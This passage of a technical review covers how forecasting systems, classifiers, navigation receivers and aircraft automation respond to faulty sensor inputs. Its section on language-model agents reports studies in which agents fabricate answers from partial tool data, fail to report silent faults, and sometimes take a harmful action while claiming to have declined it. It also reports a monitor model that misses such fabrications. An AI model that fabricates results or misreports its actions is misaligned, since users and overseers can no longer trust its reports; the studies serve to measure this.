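An innovation test has to catch the bias early. In the example, innovations from a healthy sensor have a standard deviation of 2, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate rejects readings more than 3.92 from the forecast. This test has a 71% chance of catching the first biased reading. If the filter accepts that reading, the chance of catching the second is 24%, and if it accepts the second too, the chance of catching the third is about 10%.

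Correctly rejecting the sensor's readings creates another problem. During the rejections, the filter's variance grows by 1 per cycle, and so does the predicted variance of the innovations. After three rejections, the limit has risen to 5.19, so a reading that differs from the forecast by exactly the bias passes the test. The gain is then 0.71, and the estimate jumps by 3.6. To prevent this, the engineer can keep the sensor excluded until someone has checked it.

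These figures are calculations for one simple filter. Aytin and colleagues included a Kalman filter in their comparison, but only for point estimates. The filter's error was 104% higher than their model's on synthetic data from sensors with very different biases, and 4% higher on the network of similar sensors side by side.

### Repairing the input instead

Widening a forecast's interval shows that the forecast may be wrong but doesn't correct it. If a detector identifies the faulty channel, software can remove the bad reading and forecast from the other channels. Brandt and colleagues tested a simple repair of this kind in MuViS-C, their benchmark for virtual sensors. They replaced all readings from one channel with that channel's training mean, as an operator could do with a perfect fault detector, and repeated this for every channel in all nine datasets.

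The next table compares this repair with leaving a stuck channel in place. The first two columns of numbers are relative to each model's own clean error. The last is relative to the clean error of the transformer with ordinary training, so the models can be compared.

| Model | Stuck channel left in | Replaced by mean | Replaced by mean, common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernTCN | 3.24 | 2.07 | 1.60 |
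| Transformer, ordinary training | 2.53 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| XGBoost | 1.63 | 1.36 | 1.48 |
| Transformer, fault pretraining | 1.46 | 1.21 | 1.46 |
| Transformer, input dropout | 1.73 | 1.03 | 1.31 |

After the repair, the transformer trained with input dropout had an error only 3.4% above its error on clean data. It had learned to predict from whatever channels remained. The result was consistent across datasets, and the largest increases were 16% for battery charge and 10% for heart rate.

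The 3.4% figure somewhat overstates the repair's benefit, because dropout training raised the model's clean error by 27%. Even so, this transformer had the lowest average error of all nine models after the repair. An operator could avoid most of this added error by using a more accurate model while the sensors work and switching to the dropout model when the detector finds a fault. The best choice depends on the task. For heart rate, ModernTCN's error after the repair was 8.2 beats per minute, compared with 13.2 for the dropout model.

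The dropout model can tolerate many false alarms from a fault detector. Replacing a healthy channel raises the model's error by about 3%, while leaving a stuck one in place raises it by 73%. On these averages, replacing a channel reduces the expected error once the probability of a fault exceeds about 5%. For ModernTCN, the threshold is about 48%, because it performs badly without the channel even when the channel was faulty.

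Adding a second sensor to the Gaussian example allows a direct comparison with widening. Both sensors have the same noise, and one sticks at 2. The table shows how wide an interval has to be to cover 90% of outcomes after each response.

| Response | Width for 90% coverage |
|---|---|
| None needed, both sensors healthy | 1.10 |
| Widen around the faulty forecast | 3.31 |
| Forecast the base rate | 3.29 |
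| Replace the stuck reading by its mean, same model | 1.97 |
| Replace it and use a model fitted to one sensor | 1.47 |

Widening discards nearly all the information from the healthy sensor. The repaired forecast can be less than half as wide if the model gives the remaining sensor more weight. The original model gives each sensor a weight of 0.44, while a model fitted to one sensor gives it 0.8. Dropout training can teach a network to make a similar adjustment.

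Intervals still need widening after a repair, because a model that keeps its old interval width will usually be overconfident. If errors are normal with mean zero and the old intervals covered 90%, they would cover about 89% for the dropout model but only 57% for ModernTCN after the repair. The method of Zaffran and colleagues suits this problem well because it sets the new width using calibration cases with the same channel removed.

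Widening the interval is better when the operator suspects a fault but can't tell which sensor has it, or when a common cause may have affected all of them. Replacing a reading with the mean also assumes that the sensor's failure is not informative. If floods disable gauges, a model that learned from randomly removed readings would underestimate the chance of a flood.

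## Tests of abstention by classifiers and language-model agents

A system can decline to answer when its operator can neither repair a reading nor tell how far to widen the forecast. Most systems use their own stated confidence to decide which cases to decline, but many sensor faults do not change that confidence.

### Confidence thresholds

In selective prediction, a model computes an answer and a confidence score for each case. It gives the answer if the score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. Researchers measure the share of cases the model answers, usually called "coverage", and the error rate among those answers. This coverage differs from the coverage of an interval. For forecasts of quantities, *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) uses the average loss on answered cases instead of the error rate.

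Moving the confidence threshold from strict to lenient traces the risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate against the share of cases answered. If confidence is informative, the error rate starts low and rises as the model answers harder cases. Otherwise, the curve is flat, and abstaining reduces the number of answers without lowering the error rate.

Chow's rule sets the threshold from the penalties for errors and abstentions, but an operator can also start from a tolerable error rate. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) did this with an image classifier that was wrong on 7.1% of 10,000 test images, aiming for at most 5% errors among answered cases. For each candidate threshold, Gogulapati used 1,000 labelled images to compute a cautious upper limit on the error rate, then chose the most lenient threshold whose limit was below 5%. With a confidence score based on how evenly the classifier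 spread its probabilities, the system answered 84.8% of test images and got 2.1% of those wrong. This is well below the target because the limit allows for chance and for the number of thresholds tried. The guarantee holds only if new images come from the same population as the labelled ones.

The river sensor with two readings shows what can happen when they don't. Suppose the system answers only when it is at least 90% sure, so it answers "no flood" after a low reading and abstains after a high one.

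| Sensor | Share answered | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 86.5% | 1.2% |
| Stuck on high | 0% | – |
| Stuck on low | 100% | 10% |

A sensor stuck on high makes the system useless but harmless, while one stuck on low makes it answer more often than before, with more than eight times the error rate. In the Gaussian example, the stated variance is 0.2 for every reading, so the threshold can't separate one case from another and the system answers either every case or none.

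With a threshold of 85%, the pulse classifier that Hong and colleagues tested would also accept many wrong answers on corrupted traces.

Recalibrating a classifier often does little to improve its choice of which cases to answer. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, point out that common methods such as temperature scaling rarely change how a model ranks its cases. For a two-class model like the pulse classifier, temperature scaling can't change the ranking at all. Lower confidence would make the classifier abstain more often at a fixed threshold, but if the threshold were adjusted so that it answered the same share of traces as before, it would answer the same traces and make the same errors. To select traces better, the classifier needs a score that ranks them differently, such as one that uses a second instrument.

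### Thresholds under corruption and shift

*Predicted Class Correction* (2026) includes a test of a threshold chosen on clean photographs and applied to corrupted ones. For each image, the method returns the set of classes that score well enough, and an empty set amounts to an abstention. The last column of the table is the share of images with the right class in the set, divided by the share with a non-empty set.

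| Corruption | Severity | Empty sets | Right class in set | Right class, if set not empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 3 | 6% | 84% | 90% |
| Brightness | 5 | 10% | 75% | 83% |
| Contrast | 3 | 17% | 60% | 72% |
| Contrast | 5 | 76% | 5% | 22% |
| Out-of-focus blur | 3 | 27% | 50% | 68% |
| Out-of-focus blur | 5 | 50% | 23% | 46% |
| Elastic distortion | 5 | 16% | 26% | 32% |

The system abstained more as the images got worse, but not nearly enough. Under the strongest contrast change, it abstained on three quarters of the images and was still wrong on most of the rest. Under strong elastic distortion, it abstained on only 16% of the images, although about two thirds of the sets it gave for the others omitted the right class. A sensor stuck at an ordinary value would probably trigger even fewer abstentions.

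A stricter threshold helps on average but can still fail in particular conditions. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested decision systems built on language models and counted how often their error rate on answered cases exceeded a set limit. Each limit had 27 tests, covering different environments and training runs. Three configurations used two thresholds, one set on ordinary data and one on a proxy for shifted data, and applied the stricter one to every input. With a 10% limit, they answered 33% to 52% of shifted cases and had average error rates of 3.6% to 5.8%, but still exceeded the limit in two or three of the 27 tests. With a 20% limit, one configuration exceeded it in eight tests. With a 5% limit, the three configurations answered almost nothing.

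### Escalation in a crop-insurance system

A system can pass a case on instead of leaving it unanswered. *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé, 2026) describes such a system, built for crop insurance in Kenya, where farmers photograph their maize and receive a payment if it is damaged. A small triage network estimates the probability of damage. If the estimate is above 50%, the image goes to a diagnosis network, which decides whether drought or weeds caused the damage. Otherwise the system records the crop as healthy.

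When Hagbe and colleagues added sensor noise to the triage network's copy of 3,571 test images, the share it escalated to the diagnosis network rose from 85.6% to 96.8%, and the share of damaged crops it missed fell from 3.1% to 0.3%. The system no longer saved much computation, since the diagnosis network had to process nearly every image. They regard this as a safe way to fail, because the triage network escalates cases when it is uncertain instead of making confident errors.

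A less reassuring explanation is that noise happened to make healthy crops look damaged. The triage network escalates an image when it estimates a high probability of damage, not when it is uncertain, so a fault that lowered the estimates would have hidden damage. The same noise also made the researchers' comparison model, a single network that doesn't escalate anything, more likely to call crops damaged. The share of damage it missed fell from 8.8% to 2.7%, and the share of healthy crops it called damaged rose from 28% to 68%. In another of the researchers' experiments with the cascade, noise raised the escalation rate from 86.4% to 92.6%, but the share of missed damage rose slightly, from 2.2% to 2.4%.

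Escalation also didn't correct the triage network's false alarms. The diagnosis network has no "healthy" option, so it diagnoses drought or weed damage in every healthy crop it receives. In the main test, noise raised the share of healthy crops it received from about 55% to 89%. The system was then close to calling every crop damaged, which would miss no damage but misclassify every healthy crop.

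The diagnosis network received clean images in these tests. When its images were noisy too, its score for identifying drought fell from 0.89 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect. A second model adds little if it depends on the same faulty input.

### When abstention improves the score

Some systems abstain without anyone treating it as abstention. An image-segmentation model, for example, labels only the pixels where its confidence exceeds a threshold. The usual calibration error covers only those pixels, so it can fall when the model stops labelling difficult parts of the scene.

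This happened in *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, a study of vision models for search-and-rescue robots by Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues. The study compared results on simulated images of a disaster site with results on photographs of a physical version of the site.

| | Simulated images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels labelled | 6.0% | 1.0% |
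| Accuracy on scored pixels | 54% | 98.5% |
| Calibration error | 0.448 | 0.035 |

If the scored pixels are typical of the labelled ones, the model correctly labelled about 3% of the simulated scenes and 1% of the real ones. A robot operator would have learned less about the real site, even though the accuracy and calibration scores were much better there.

A second model had to choose a class for every image patch, so it couldn't improve its score by abstaining. Its accuracy fell from 60% to 58%, and its calibration error rose from 0.385 to 0.403. Split conformal prediction avoided errors for this model only by returning all five classes for every patch. A method that adjusted to observed misses covered 91% of outcomes with an average of 3.5 classes per patch, which is somewhat informative.

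This test switches from simulated images to photographs rather than introducing a sensor fault, and it uses only 52 simulated and 72 real images. Still, a fault that made most of a scene unrecognizable could improve the score in the same way. An evaluation should therefore report the share of cases answered alongside the error rate and calibration, and compare methods at the same share.

### Whether language-model agents report a faulty value

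A language-model agent is a program in which a language model calls tools, such as databases and web services, and acts on what they return. A faulty tool result is similar to a faulty sensor reading. Agents can describe their inputs in words, so researchers can test separately whether an agent detects a fault, reports it to the user, and changes its answer or forecast. Most experiments measure only one or two of these.

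Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six models: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each in one version with extended reasoning and one without. The agents worked through 24 multi-step tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking and vehicle control. Kraishan injected a single fault in most of the 1,920 trials. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout. Others silently corrupted the result by changing a number by 20% to 60%, which is similar to a scaling fault, or by dropping an item from a list or replacing a field. Kraishan excluded trials in which the planned fault never occurred, leaving 1,694 for analysis.

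| Tool result | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| Correct value | 306 | 26.8% |

The last row shows that agents often reported problems when the tool had worked. If they would have done so equally often in the other trials without a fault, the wrong value prompted a report in only about 44% of the trials that would otherwise have had none, compared with 88% for explicit errors.

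These rates measure whether agents mentioned a fault, so an agent that detected one without mentioning it would count as having missed it. Another language model scored each trial from the agent's next message, and its scores matched a human's on 86% of a sample.

Extended reasoning did not make the agents more likely to report faults. The reasoning versions treated a fault as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than the other versions of the same models. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but were no more likely to finish the task in the same state as they did without a fault. Adding an instruction to check every tool result didn't help the two Claude versions that received it, which reported 60.6% of silent faults without the instruction and 59.6% with it.

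Agents recovered from faults in about 56% of trials whether or not they had reported a problem. Within the same type of fault, agents that reported a problem recovered somewhat more often, but the relationship was no longer statistically clear once Kraishan also accounted for which model was running. The recovery measure checks only the final state of the simulated environment, so it doesn't detect when an agent reads a wrong fuel level and repeats it to the user.

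### Answers built on incomplete data

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, injected nine types of fault, and checked the agents' final answers. The table covers 525 faulted runs per agent, or 2,100 in total. A run counts as an honest failure if the agent said the data were unavailable or gave no result.

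| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| All four | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

The type of fault affected the fabrication rate more than the choice of agent did. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in fabrication. When the system denied permission to read a file, 15.3% ended in fabrication and 78.1% in an honest failure. The figure for partial data is probably too low, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred.

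"Fabricated" is a broad label here that covers more than invented numbers. In one example, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up correctly and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. This is the same mistake a forecasting model makes when it uses readings from a faulty sensor as if they were correct.

Kaynar and colleagues varied only what the tool returned at the same point in each task, to separate the effect of the data from other features of the fault. A plausible reading led to more fabrication than no reading. The fabrication rate was 35.2% with misleading partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result and 16.0% with an explicit denial.

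The remedies worked best on faults that were already visible to the agents. An instruction never to make up a value reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but with partial data the rate rose from 38% to 40%. A second, stronger model that monitored the agent reduced fabrication to 10.8% overall and to 32.1% with partial data. The monitor began supervising only after an error appeared, so it never intervened in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs. It also checked whether the numbers in an answer came from the tools' output, but a correct sum of incomplete rows passes that check.

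When Kaynar and colleagues removed the agents' step-by-step reasoning altogether, the overall fabrication rate rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kraishan, who compared models with and without an extended reasoning phase. Some reasoning may be enough to catch an obvious gap, with little gain from more.

### Whether agents stop when they should

A test in which an agent can only complete its task or fail cannot measure how well the agent judges when to abstain. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in only one detail, but the agent should complete one and decline the other. In one example, the agent has to confirm that a policy document is the approved 2024 version, but the file's metadata lists the version as 2024 and the official registry lists it as 2025. An agent that always acts,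 or always refuses, gets none of the pairs right.

Across 17 models, the average success rate was 80.6% when the agent should act and 59.1% when it should abstain. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, models got 56% of pairs right when tools failed and 28% when evidence conflicted. Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight categories and the one most similar to a pair of sensors that disagree.

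Some tasks contained problems that agents could discover only while working. In 74% of the failures to abstain on these tasks, a tool had already returned evidence of the problem, but the agent went ahead anyway. More data would not have helped in those cases. The figure doesn't show whether the agent overlooked the evidence or recognized it and failed to act.

The agents' messages did not always match their actions. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have abstained, it avoided the harmful action but never told the user that it was declining. In 2.6%, it took the action and then said it had declined. In some of these runs, the agent canceled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions were contradictory. A test that scored only the final message would count many of these runs as successful abstentions.

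Newer models aren't reliably better at abstaining. Later Claude and Gemini models abstained more accurately than earlier ones in the same family, but later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at completing tasks and worse at declining them.

### Invented data panels

A language model can also treat the amount of data it is shown as a reason to answer. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models whether an asset's price would rise over a coming period, which is close to a coin toss. Each model could give a probability, search the web or decline the question as unpredictable. Aggarwal used 24 combinations of asset and date, and varied the data panel shown with each question. Aggarwal invented data by copying values for the same asset from another date and making them consistent with each other.

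| Data shown | Models that gave a probability |
|---|---|
| Short panel with price and two indicators | 24.5% |
| Full panel, real data | 37.6% |
| Full panel, technical indicators from another date | 38.3% |
| Full panel, every number from another date | 36.8% |

The invented panels had about the same effect as the real one, as the theory of faulty readings inside the training range would predict, because nothing in the invented panel showed that it was wrong. When a mismatch was visible, models rarely gave a probability. In a related experiment with 40 cases, they gave one in 54.0% of decisions with the right panel, 3.5% with another asset's panel, and 6.5% with no panel.

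Results varied widely between models. The three Claude models gave a probability in 1.4% of cases with the short panel and 40.3% with either the real or the fully invented one. Four models never gave a probability, though one of them mostly produced output that the software couldn't read. Three others gave one nearly every time.

Aggarwal counts any probability as a commitment, even 50%, so an agent can commit without being overconfident. An answer of 52%, for example, is close to a base-rate forecast, which is a sensible response to an uninformative panel. In the 40-case experiment, only 7.5% of decisions with the full panel gave a probability at least 15 points away from 50%. The average distance from 50% rose slightly, from 4.7 points without a panel to 7.7 points with the full one.

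More than half of those small moves were in the wrong direction. The Brier score with the full panel was 0.281, compared with 0.250 for always answering 50%, so the skill was about −0.12. The models tended to follow recent price trends and usually agreed with each other. They might have had positive skill in a period when trends continued, so this result is weaker evidence about calibration than the number of forecasts suggests.

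When Aggarwal told the models to classify the question by predictability before acting, the share that gave a probability with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An equally long instruction to be thorough reduced it only to 47.6%. The models could apparently identify unpredictable questions but often didn't use that judgment unless the prompt asked them to. Aggarwal's instruction may have worked better than Kraishan's because it was more specific than "check the result".

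### Whether warnings change a full forecast

The agent experiments mostly measure answers and actions, so they can't show whether a model widens its forecast when it treats its data as suspect. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models for five quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, which show both the center and the spread of a forecast. The data were fast-growing series that might suddenly reverse, including COVID-19 cases in 60 countries, house prices in 19 American metropolitan areas and 12 episodes of hyperinflation. They scored the whole distribution against the outcome.

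More capable models made worse long-range forecasts on these series. They detected the growth and extended it, which raised their upper quantiles far above the eventual outcomes. Merrill and colleagues then added the sentence "the current trend may or may not continue" to see whether a general warning would help. The table gives the rank correlation between a model's general capability and its forecast quality. A negative value means more capable models did worse.

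| Data | No warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | −0.54 | −0.60 |
| Hyperinflation | −0.59 | −0.50 |
| House prices | −0.67 | −0.26 |

The warning partly removed the pattern for house prices but not for COVID-19 or hyperinflation, so the claim in the paper's introduction that it failed everywhere is too strong. The correlation also doesn't directly measure whether forecasts improved. If the warning had improved every model's forecast by a similar amount, the ranking of models, and therefore the correlation, would have stayed the same.

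Telling the models which country's COVID-19 cases they were forecasting, and from what date, changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. Naming the series made no difference for hyperinflation, although the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions about it. In a forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly warned that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform), adding downside uncertainty", but its forecasts hardly reflected this risk, with medians about seven million times higher than the outcome.

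Merrill and colleagues warned models about the trend but not about the instrument. Context is Key, a benchmark that adds written context to numerical series, includes tasks that describe a sensor problem, and it scores full distributions. But the text in these tasks describes what is wrong with the sensor, so a good score would show that a model can use a diagnosis it is given, but not that it can diagnose the fault itself. An experimenter could test both abilities by corrupting the history with and without a written warning, and comparing the resulting quantiles with the model's forecast from clean data.

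## Practice: how often deployed systems widen, fall back or stay sharp

Pilots use satellite navigation to descend through cloud toward a runway they can't yet see, so engineers had to decide in advance what a receiver should do when a satellite sends a bad signal. The deployed system routinely widens its stated uncertainty or withdraws its answer, and its American operator publishes counts of these events. For other systems, the evidence on practice comes mostly from written rules, accident reports and reviews of published models.

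### How a navigation receiver handles a bad signal

A receiver calculates its position from its distances to several satellites. If one satellite's clock is wrong, the measured distance to it is too long or too short. The receiver usually has more satellites in view than it needs, so it can check whether the distances agree.

The book chapter *Advanced RAIM* (receiver autonomous integrity monitoring) introduces this kind of check with two instruments that measure the same coordinate. They read 0 and 10, and each normally has errors with a standard deviation of 1. If both were working normally, the best estimate would be the average, 5, and the gap between the readings, divided by √2, would follow a standard normal distribution. Here that value is about 7, so at least one instrument is almost certainly faulty.

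In an aircraft, the full procedure has four steps:

1. **Consistency test.** The receiver computes its position from all the satellites, then again without each satellite or group that might be faulty. If one of these positions differs from the full solution by more than a threshold, the receiver raises an alert or looks for a set of satellites that passes the test.
2. **Protection level.** A fault can be too small for the test to detect. The receiver therefore computes a distance that the position error should almost never exceed, even with an undetected fault.
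3. **Alert limit.** Each flight procedure has a maximum tolerable error. It is 35 meters vertically and 40 meters horizontally for LPV-200, an approach that can bring an aircraft down to 200 feet before the pilot has to see the runway.
4. **Withdrawal.** If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the pilot can't use the position for that procedure, although it may still be good enough for a less demanding one.

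Step 4 uses the protection level because nobody knows the actual error during a flight, as Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011) explains. A receiver can therefore withdraw an accurate position.

For a single coordinate, the protection level L solves

2Q(L/σ₀) + Σ pₖ Q((L − Tₖ)/σₖ) = permitted risk.

Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z, and σ₀ is the standard deviation of the full solution. For each possible fault k, pₖ is its probability, Tₖ is the test threshold, and σₖ is the standard deviation of the solution that leaves out the suspect satellites. The first term is the risk when nothing is wrong. The sum is the risk from faults that pass the test because the two solutions differ by no more than Tₖ. For LPV-200, the permitted risk is 2 in 10 million per approach.

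A made-up example shows how much this adds. Suppose four instruments measure the same height, each with a standard deviation of 1 meter and a fault probability of 1 in 100,000, and the designers accept four false alerts per million tests. The average of all four has a standard deviation of 0.5 meters, and the threshold is 1.41 meters. The protection level is 2.9 meters, compared with 2.6 with no allowance for faults. With a fault probability of 1 in 100, it would be 4.0 meters. The test is not very sensitive, because a bias in one instrument moves the average by only a quarter of its size. The bias has to reach about 5.6 meters before the test detects it half the time.

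Unlike the mixture rule, this method doesn't need a probability distribution for what a faulty sensor would read. *Advanced RAIM* rejects such a distribution for satellites because it would have to be so wide that the resulting bounds would be useless. The protection level instead assumes the worst fault that could pass the test, so errors should stay inside it more often than the permitted risk implies.

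The protection level also doesn't widen gradually as satellite readings become inconsistent. Navipedia quotes an aviation standard under which the horizontal level of a receiver working on its own "is not affected by actual measurements". It depends on the satellite geometry and the assumed errors, like the variance of a standard Kalman filter, so an engineer can compute it in advance. Only the consistency test uses the readings. *Advanced RAIM* treats the protection level as infinite when the test fails, so a receiver that can't exclude the fault goes straight from its usual interval to none.

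The test misses faults that cause matching errors. If both instruments in the first example had the same bias, the gap between them would look normal. Similarly, if the control center of a satellite system sends wrong data about the Earth's orientation to all its satellites, the distances can agree on a false position. Faults that affected many satellites at once have occurred twice in GLONASS, the Russian system. The chapter proposes using satellites from a second system as well and assuming that both systems won't fail together. Such an assumption needs checking, because stations did fail together in ShakeAlert's false alarm.

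### How often the American system widens its bounds

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adds an outside check through its Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS). As FAA's *Air Navigation* describes, ground stations at precisely surveyed locations monitor the navigation satellites. Master stations use their data to compute corrections, which other satellites broadcast to aircraft. WAAS also broadcasts an error bound for each navigation satellite. When a bound no longer covers the satellite's errors, WAAS sends an alert that raises the bound. Receivers then give that satellite less weight or exclude it, and their protection levels increase.

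The FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026) counts these alerts for the last three months of 2025. There were about 155 in 92 days, or 1.7 a day. Three satellites broadcast nearly identical sets of alerts, so adding their totals would count most alerts three times. The daily figure is a real rate of automatic widening in response to suspect measurements, but it doesn't show how many aircraft were affected or how much their protection levels rose.

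The effect on availability depends on what the pilot wants to do. The table shows results for Barrow, Alaska, which had the lowest availability of the sites in Alaska and the continental United States.

| Approach | Horizontal limit | Vertical limit | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 40 m | None | 99.57% |
| LPV | 40 m | 50 m | 99.46% |
| LPV-200 | 40 m | 35 m | 98.93% |

LPV-200 was unavailable at Barrow for a total of about one day during the quarter, although the positions were probably accurate for much of that time. When the vertical protection level was within 50 meters, 95% of vertical errors were below 2 meters, but the protection level was above 33.7 meters for 1% of the time. The margin is this large because the error should almost never exceed the protection level. Issuing a width is also more useful than issuing a simple "use" or "don't use", because under the three limits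 the same protection level can rule out one approach and permit another.

Most losses of availability came from changes in the world rather than faulty equipment. Solar storms disturb the upper atmosphere, which delays the signals unpredictably, and WAAS widens its bounds when it detects this. For December 2025, the FAA lists 24 days on which geomagnetic activity reduced the availability of LPV or LPV-200 somewhere in the United States or Canada, and only one episode of satellite maintenance that did so, from December 14 to 16. Treating all the widening in this system as a response to sensor faults would greatly overestimate how often such faults cause it.

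India's equivalent system can widen much further. *GNSS SBAS constellation specific monthly analysis summary April 2026* (2026), an analysis in the trade magazine Coordinates, describes a day when the system's vertical protection level peaked near 200 meters. That is about four times the LPV limit, so a bound that wide amounts to abstaining from landing guidance. One day can't show how often this happens.

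The FAA has recorded no failure of WAAS to cover its errors since the system opened to the public in August 2000. It counts a failure when the error exceeds the protection level and WAAS takes more than 6.2 seconds to correct it. In late 2025, the narrowest margin among 41 monitoring sites was in Puerto Vallarta, Mexico, where the horizontal protection level was still three times the largest error.

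Twenty-five years without a failure can't prove that failures are as rare as LPV-200 requires. If nothing goes wrong in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so confirming a rate of 2 in 10 million would take 15 million independent approaches without a failure. Since August 2000, one site has had only about 5.3 million periods of 150 seconds, the length the FAA uses for an approach. More sites add less than their number suggests, because they see many of the same satellites. *Advanced RAIM* similarly concludes that past service can't establish the low fault probabilities in the formula, so the operators of satellite systems also have to commit to them publicly.

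If a warning appears during the final part of an approach that the check has failed, FAA guidance is that pilots should climb away and treat the displayed position as "advisory only". If they expect before departure that the check will be unavailable, they can use other equipment, change the route, delay the flight or cancel it. Aircraft that rely on GPS without WAAS for instrument flight must also carry another approved means of navigation. These rules make abstention practical, since the pilot nearly always has something else to use, but they aren't evidence of how often pilots follow them.

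Some receivers stay sharp even when they are wrong. According to the same guidance, a hand-held receiver inside a cockpit can lose satellite signals blocked by the aircraft's structure and, without RAIM, show a wrong position with no warning. The FAA doesn't authorize such receivers for instrument flight.

### Weather centers

Weather centers usually respond to a suspect reading before they make a forecast. They either reject it, as in the Met Office system that Lorenc described, or reduce its weight, as ECMWF often does. Either response widens the stated uncertainty, as long as the center computes that uncertainty from the weights it actually used.

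The Kalman filter with a stated variance of 1 shows how large the effect is. The table shows that when ECMWF reran the second storm of December 1999, the smallest weight any station's reading kept was 16%.

| Treatment of the reading | Gain | Stated standard deviation afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 16% weight | 0.14 | 1.31 |
| Rejected | 0 | 1.41 |

With only one sensor, rejecting a reading makes the estimate 41% less precise, and the filter allows for this automatically. With ten other sensors of the same quality at the same place, the loss would be only about 4%. A national forecast may therefore hardly widen when one station fails, and that can be the right response. At a remote station with no neighbors, rejecting a reading should widen the forecast much more.

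Centers that use ensembles also inflate the spread, because an ensemble can be too narrow even when every instrument works. A constant inflation factor doesn't change when a station is faulty, so the number of centers that use inflation would be a poor measure of how they handle sensor faults. It would be more useful to know how often rejected observations led to a wider public forecast, but neither Lorenc nor Tavolato and Isaksen report this.

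### Two aircraft accidents

On June 1, 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. The measured speeds no longer agreed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the French investigators' final report, the flight control system reacted as designed by rejecting the air data, disconnecting the autopilot and automatic thrust, and switching to a mode with fewer protections against dangerous maneuvers.

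The speed on the left display was wrong for only 29 seconds, but the copilot at the controls repeatedly pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet and stalled. The crew never recognized the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone aboard.

The stall warning also abstained when the measured speeds became invalid. It had sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and it stopped although the wing was by then at an extreme angle to the air. When the copilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speeds became valid again and the warning resumed. A crew that didn't know why the warning had stopped could have taken the silence to mean that the danger had passed. A system that abstains should therefore show this in a way that looks different from a normal reading.

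The crash of Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, shows the opposite failure. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. It had a control function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when the wing's angle to the oncoming air seemed too high. According to the Indonesian investigators' report, as quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), the design relied on a single sensor for that angle. The sensor was misaligned, so its readings were too high.

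SINTEF (2020), a Norwegian research organization, lists several effects of that one bias: a false stall warning, wrong airspeed and altitude displays, and the nose-down commands from MCAS. If the pilots countered a command while the reading stayed high, MCAS could issue another after five seconds. Like the flood model with a stuck sensor, MCAS did not use the growing evidence that something was wrong.

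Bellamy (2019) reports that the investigators made 89 findings, which went beyond the sensor to include poor reporting by pilots, gaps in training and weak oversight of the aircraft's certification. In their statement in HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, they called the design and certification of MCAS inadequate and noted that neither the flight manual nor crew training mentioned it.

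In the Air France case, rejecting the speed readings was reasonable. Most of the harm came from the handover, when a surprised crew took over with the same unreliable instruments and fewer protections. Chow's rule treats the penalty for abstaining as a known number, but here it depended on how well two pilots would fly by hand at night over the ocean. Training, a clear procedure and a backup that doesn't use the failed sensor can all reduce that penalty. In the Lion Air case, the function could have stopped acting once its input was in doubt. The crew would have temporarily lost a function meant for unusual conditions, which was probably a small risk compared with the danger of repeated nose-down commands.

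Neither case can provide a rate, because investigators write reports like these in response to crashes. The account of the Air France accident could be exactly the same even if autopilots had disconnected safely on a thousand other flights after similar faults. Finding out whether disconnecting is usually the better choice would require knowing how often sensors disagreed, what the automation did each time and how each flight ended.

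### Four quantities in counts of practice

A survey might find that 60% of models "handle uncertainty", but that could refer to any of four things:

- The developers reported calibration or some other measure of uncertainty.
- They checked it on inputs from faulty sensors.
- The deployed system widens its forecast or abstains automatically when a sensor is suspect.
- The people who use the forecast then act differently.

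Reporting uncertainty, widening it and abstaining are separate behaviors. A model that always gives an interval of ±2 °C reports its uncertainty but never widens it. The Airbus in the Air France accident abstained automatically without giving the pilots any probability.

#### Reporting uncertainty

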